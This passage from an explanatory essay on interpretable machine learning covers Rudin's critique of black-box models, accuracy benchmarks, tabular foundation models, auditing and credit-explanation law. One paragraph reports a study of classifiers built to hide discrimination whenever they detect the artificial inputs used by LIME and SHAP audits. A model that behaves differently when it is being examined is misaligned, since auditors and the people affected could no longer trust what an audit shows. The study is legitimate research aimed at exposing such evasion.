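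Rudin also objects that explanations can misrepresent the black box. If a surrogate agrees with a black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the remaining 10%, and even a surrogate with nearly identical predictions can use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of the same dependence. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Fitting a straight line to a curved effect of age can make part of that effect look like an effect of race.

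This objection works well against surrogates but less well against other kinds of sensitivity analysis. If an analyst runs the house-price model with and without a garden, both prices come from the model itself, so neither is an approximation. Rudin would call such results summaries of predictions rather than explanations, because they leave out how the model works. That can matter in court, because COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime and judges have to take it into account themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, whereas they could see at once whether a three-rule model included it.

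Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task might require a black box, but had not encountered such a task by 2018. The claim about accuracy is therefore empirical, and benchmarks can test it.

### How much accuracy readable models give up

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues compared nine readable methods on 137 regression datasets and seven on 79 classification datasets. They count these as sixteen methods, although several appear in both groups. In regression, Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs) ranked first. The next group included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Its raw scores were not significantly different from those of EBMs. Decision trees and ordinary linear models were in the last group.

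In classification, EBMs did slightly better than the other methods and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did worst, while the other five performed similarly. Choosing the right readable model therefore matters more for predicting a price than for predicting a yes or no. Billa and colleagues tested no black boxes, so we can't tell from their results how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model.

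Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven other models on twenty datasets, using 68,500 training runs. Five of the other models were black boxes, including random forests and two kinds of boosted trees. Kruschel and colleagues concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and similarly found that neither generalized additive models nor neural networks were consistently better, though neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features.

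Jia and colleagues found that EBMs with four selected interactions outperformed XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees, on small regression datasets. The EBMs had an average rank of 2.37 among six models, compared with 3.30 for XGBoost. TabPFN did best, with 1.63.

TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a pretrained network that can make predictions for a new table without further training. Such models now lead TabArena, a benchmark that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, built from 51 datasets they selected by hand from 1,053. TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system based on pairwise comparisons. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, it should win on this share of datasets:

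1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

*TabAbax* (2026) lists the ratings as of October 2026. The table adds the expected share of wins against EBMs and the average gap to the best method on each dataset. Every model except Kumo-Tabular is a tuned combination of several versions.

| Model | Elo | Expected wins against EBMs | Gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |
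| CatBoost, a kind of boosted trees | 1,400 | 70% | 16.7% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 39% | 22.7% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

CatBoost should beat EBMs on about 70% of datasets, but its average gap to the best method is only four percentage points smaller than theirs. EBMs also do better than random forests, which are much harder to interpret. Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well against the black-box models of 2018, but it is much weaker against the best foundation models, which nearly always beat EBMs, and by a larger margin.

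The EBMs' score also slightly overstates their performance, because it comes from combining several of them. When they predict a price, the combination still has one curve per feature, since a weighted average of sums is still a sum. Averaged probabilities can't be split into one curve per feature in this way, because an EBM's curves add up to log odds. With default settings, EBMs have a rating of 1,192.

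TabArena contains only datasets for which a random split into training and test cases is appropriate. A hospital may instead need predictions for next year's patients or for those of another hospital. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark, includes such cases. According to *TabAbax*, Kumo-Tabular leads there too, but its expected share of wins against LightGBM, another kind of boosted trees, is 83%, compared with 96% on TabArena. Prior Labs reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), its paper on the latest TabPFN, that tuned conventional neural networks still do better on large datasets and on predictions for later periods or new groups.

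Additive models may cope relatively well with unfamiliar data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built an additive model from smooth curves and tested it on 300 datasets, where it ranked in the top third. On 40 regression datasets, they also held out a connected region of cases for testing, and the additive model lost significantly less accuracy than LightGBM. But the model includes a term for every pair of features, or 190 heatmaps for 20 features, so few people could read it in full.

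Other researchers try to make an accurate network interpretable. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, insert a sparse autoencoder before a network's last layer and describe its units with short rules, such as "unmarried, under 38 and without much education". On a dataset of hand gestures, the network had an F1 score of 0.634, compared with 0.638 for XGBoost and 0.448 for a decision tree. The network is not fully interpretable, although Elhadri and colleagues call it that. On one dataset, an average prediction involves 115 active units. The rules they list for a dataset about income cover 24% to 82% of the cases that strongly activate each unit, and some units have no rule but still affect the prediction.

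### Models that share their weights across datasets

Foundation models also change what component analysis can reveal. Training an ordinary model stores information about houses in its parameters, so the prediction is f(x; θ). A tabular foundation model receives the training table D along with the new case:

ŷ = f(x, D; θ)

The parameters θ come from pretraining, often on synthetic tables, and stay the same whatever data D contains. Reading them might show how the model learns from tables in general, but not how much a garden adds to the price of a house in a particular town.

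Anyone looking for that information inside the model has to study its activations, which do depend on D. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) does this with probes, simple models trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. It reports evidence that TabPFN's activations contain the coefficients of a linear regression and the intermediate values of more complex formulas. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

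Probes can also show how far into the network the answer becomes readable. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applied them to 49 datasets. In the second version of TabPFN, the probes' average accuracy rose from 47% at layer 8 to 78% at layer 9. In a similar model, TabICLv2, a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted the class with 82% accuracy from the activations after an early stage, compared with 86% for the complete model. These results can help someone design such a model, but they wouldn't help a homeowner understand a price.

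Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, make the last step of the calculation readable. Their model predicts a weighted average of the training labels:

ŷ = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

One foundation model predicts by taking a weighted average of known examples. It might value a house at 402 by giving weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to houses that sold for 400, 420 and 380. The owner can check whether these houses are good comparisons, but can't see why they were chosen, because an opaque network determines which houses count as similar. On 55 datasets, the model was about as accurate as other foundation models.

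Sensitivity analysis works as before, and some of it becomes easier. To test how well the model predicts without floor area, an analyst can simply delete that column from D, without retraining. Deleting a row shows the influence of one training example. After each deletion, however, the model has to process the whole table again. Prior Labs saves the processed training rows so that each further prediction takes well under a second, but this helps only while the table stays the same.

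### What explanations cost

The cost of sensitivity analysis depends mainly on the number of predictions. For a dataset with 1,000 cases and 20 features, the main methods need roughly the following:

| Task | Predictions |
|---|---|
| ICE curve with 50 points for one case | 50 |
| Accumulated local effects of one feature | 2,000 |
| Permutation importance of all features, with one shuffle each | 21,000 |
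| Partial dependence on one feature, with 50 points | 50,000 |
| Exact Shapley values for one case, with 100 reference cases | 105 million |

If each prediction takes a thousandth of a second, permutation importance takes 21 seconds and computing exact Shapley values takes 29 hours. If the model is a commercial service that charges for each prediction, the number of predictions also determines the bill.

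Sampling reduces computation but makes the results less stable. Jia and colleagues used at most 500 combinations of masked features because querying TabPFN is computationally demanding. With 100 combinations, they selected eight interactions, 60% of which matched those found with 500. The accuracy of the resulting EBMs changed little, so the smaller sample was good enough for building a model, but it would be a poor basis for telling someone which interactions matter.

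Reading a coefficient or a rule requires no predictions, but training a readable model can take longer. Billa and colleagues found that GOSDT, which searches for the best small tree, took about a hundred times as long to train as the standard algorithm for decision trees. Its trees were smaller and about equally accurate. Training happens once, though, while sensitivity analysis has to be repeated for each new question. A bank that explains thousands of decisions a day could therefore save computing time overall by using a readable model, even if it takes longer to train.

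Component analysis of large neural networks mainly takes research effort. Nobody can say how long it will take to understand a network's units, or whether anyone will succeed, whereas an analyst can estimate how long 21,000 predictions will take. Even for a language model with 67 million parameters, the decomposition lost a good deal of the model's ability.

### What auditors can do with queries and with weights

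An auditor who can only submit inputs and see predictions can still draw ICE curves, search for counterfactuals and test whether a forbidden feature affects the result. With labelled cases, they can also measure permutation importance. For a simple model, this may be enough to recover the formula. Suppose an auditor knows that the house-price model has the form

price = a × area + b × garden + c × area × garden

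The model predicts 200 for a house of 100 square metres without a garden, so a is 2. With a garden, it predicts 310, so b + 100c is 110. For a house of 200 square metres with a garden, it predicts 560, so b + 200c is 160. These two equations give c = 0.5 and b = 60, so three queries are enough to recover the whole model.

Companies may prefer black boxes because, as Rudin points out, they can't easily charge for each prediction if customers could use three simple rules instead.

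For a large network, queries reveal much less. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors also need access to the weights, activations and gradients. Gradients let auditors search more efficiently for inputs that cause harmful outputs. With access to the model's internals, auditors can also look for the mechanism behind a failure and train the model further to find out whether it has abilities that ordinary queries don't bring out.

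A model's owner can also mislead an auditor who relies on queries. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that discriminated by race or sex on real cases but used harmless features when they detected the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate. Both methods then often failed to reveal the discrimination. The trick works because the artificial cases look unusual, so testing only realistic cases would make the deception harder. An auditor with the weights could look for the part of the model that detects artificial cases, although it might be hard to find in a large network.

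Auditors need data as well as weights, because without data they can't measure permutation importance or tell which combinations of features are realistic. Casper and colleagues therefore also recommend giving auditors documentation, training data and internal test results. Companies worry that their models might leak, so Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work at a secure site, or through an interface that runs their analyses without letting them copy the weights.

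ProPublica had less access than any of these auditors. It worked from the scores that COMPAS had already given to real people, so it could not enter the same person's answers twice with one changed. Such a test might have made the dispute about race easier to settle.

### Whether explanations help people

Access to a model's coefficients doesn't guarantee that people will use them well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York. A control group had no model, while the others used a linear regression with either two or eight features and its coefficients either shown or hidden. For each apartment, participants with a model first guessed its prediction, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate.

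People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but this better understanding did not make them follow the model more closely than the others did.

The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's prediction was much too high. People who saw the coefficients were worse at correcting this mistake than people who saw only the predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients overloaded people with information and kept them from noticing that the apartment was unusual. In a later experiment, pointing out unusual features helped participants correct the model, whether or not they saw the coefficients.

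These experiments tested coefficients against no explanation, not against sensitivity analysis. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists who used either additive models or SHAP values for a black box. They interviewed and observed 11 people and surveyed 197. The data scientists trusted both tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. People can misunderstand a readable model even if it is faithful to itself by definition, as the 46% error rate on questions about CALM's curves also suggests.

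*Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* asked users to rate the explainability of five common kinds of model on four datasets. The trade-off between accuracy and perceived explainability was less gradual from simple to complex models than is usually assumed, and it depended on the application. These ratings have limited value because people can find a model clear and still misread it.

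Different people may also need different models. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) trained 92 versions of an EBM that predicted bicycle rentals with comparable accuracy. The versions differed in their features, the number of interactions and the detail of their curves. In an experiment with 108 people, an algorithm chose versions for some participants based on how well they had done with earlier ones. These participants ended up with different versions, but their conclusions were not significantly better than those of the control group. Rosenberger and colleagues also cite two meta-studies, both of which concluded that improvements in people's performance could not be attributed to explanations.

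The evidence gives little reason to prefer either family for everyday decisions made with a model's help. People can better predict what a small, readable model will do, which is useful to someone who has to plan around its decisions. But catching its mistakes seems to depend more on noticing that a case is unusual.

### Legal duties to explain

European Union law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

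Disclosing a complex mathematical formula or describing every step in detail is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the applicant how far different personal data would have changed the result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, so sensitivity analysis may satisfy the law where disclosing the parameters would not. Disclosing a short scoring system might still be enough, since an applicant could follow how its points add up.

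Describing the effect of one change at a time can also mislead when either of two causes is enough for a refusal. For example, an applicant with both a low income and a recent default may need to know that only changing both would help.

The Court also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An authority could therefore examine the formula even if the applicant receives only a summary.

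In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to the specific reasons why a lender refused them credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons, not just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score, and the reasons must accurately describe factors it actually considered. A surrogate that relies on different features from the original model could therefore produce an unlawful notice.

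The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls are the reasons. Suppose an applicant has 20 points for income and 10 for credit history:

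| | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 10 |
| Average of those who just passed | 25 | 22 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | 24 |
| Shortfall against those who just passed | 5 | 12 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 15 | 14 |

The first method gives credit history as the main reason and the second gives income, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both methods are acceptable under the commentary. Shapley values also depend on the choice of reference cases, so a lender that uses them to explain a black-box model faces the same ambiguity.

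In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. It added that lenders who use post-hoc explanations must be able to check that the explanations are accurate, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circular.

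US lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted against an applicant or what change would have helped. A refused applicant in Chicago might learn only that their income was too low, while one in Vienna might learn that earning another €200 a month would have been enough.
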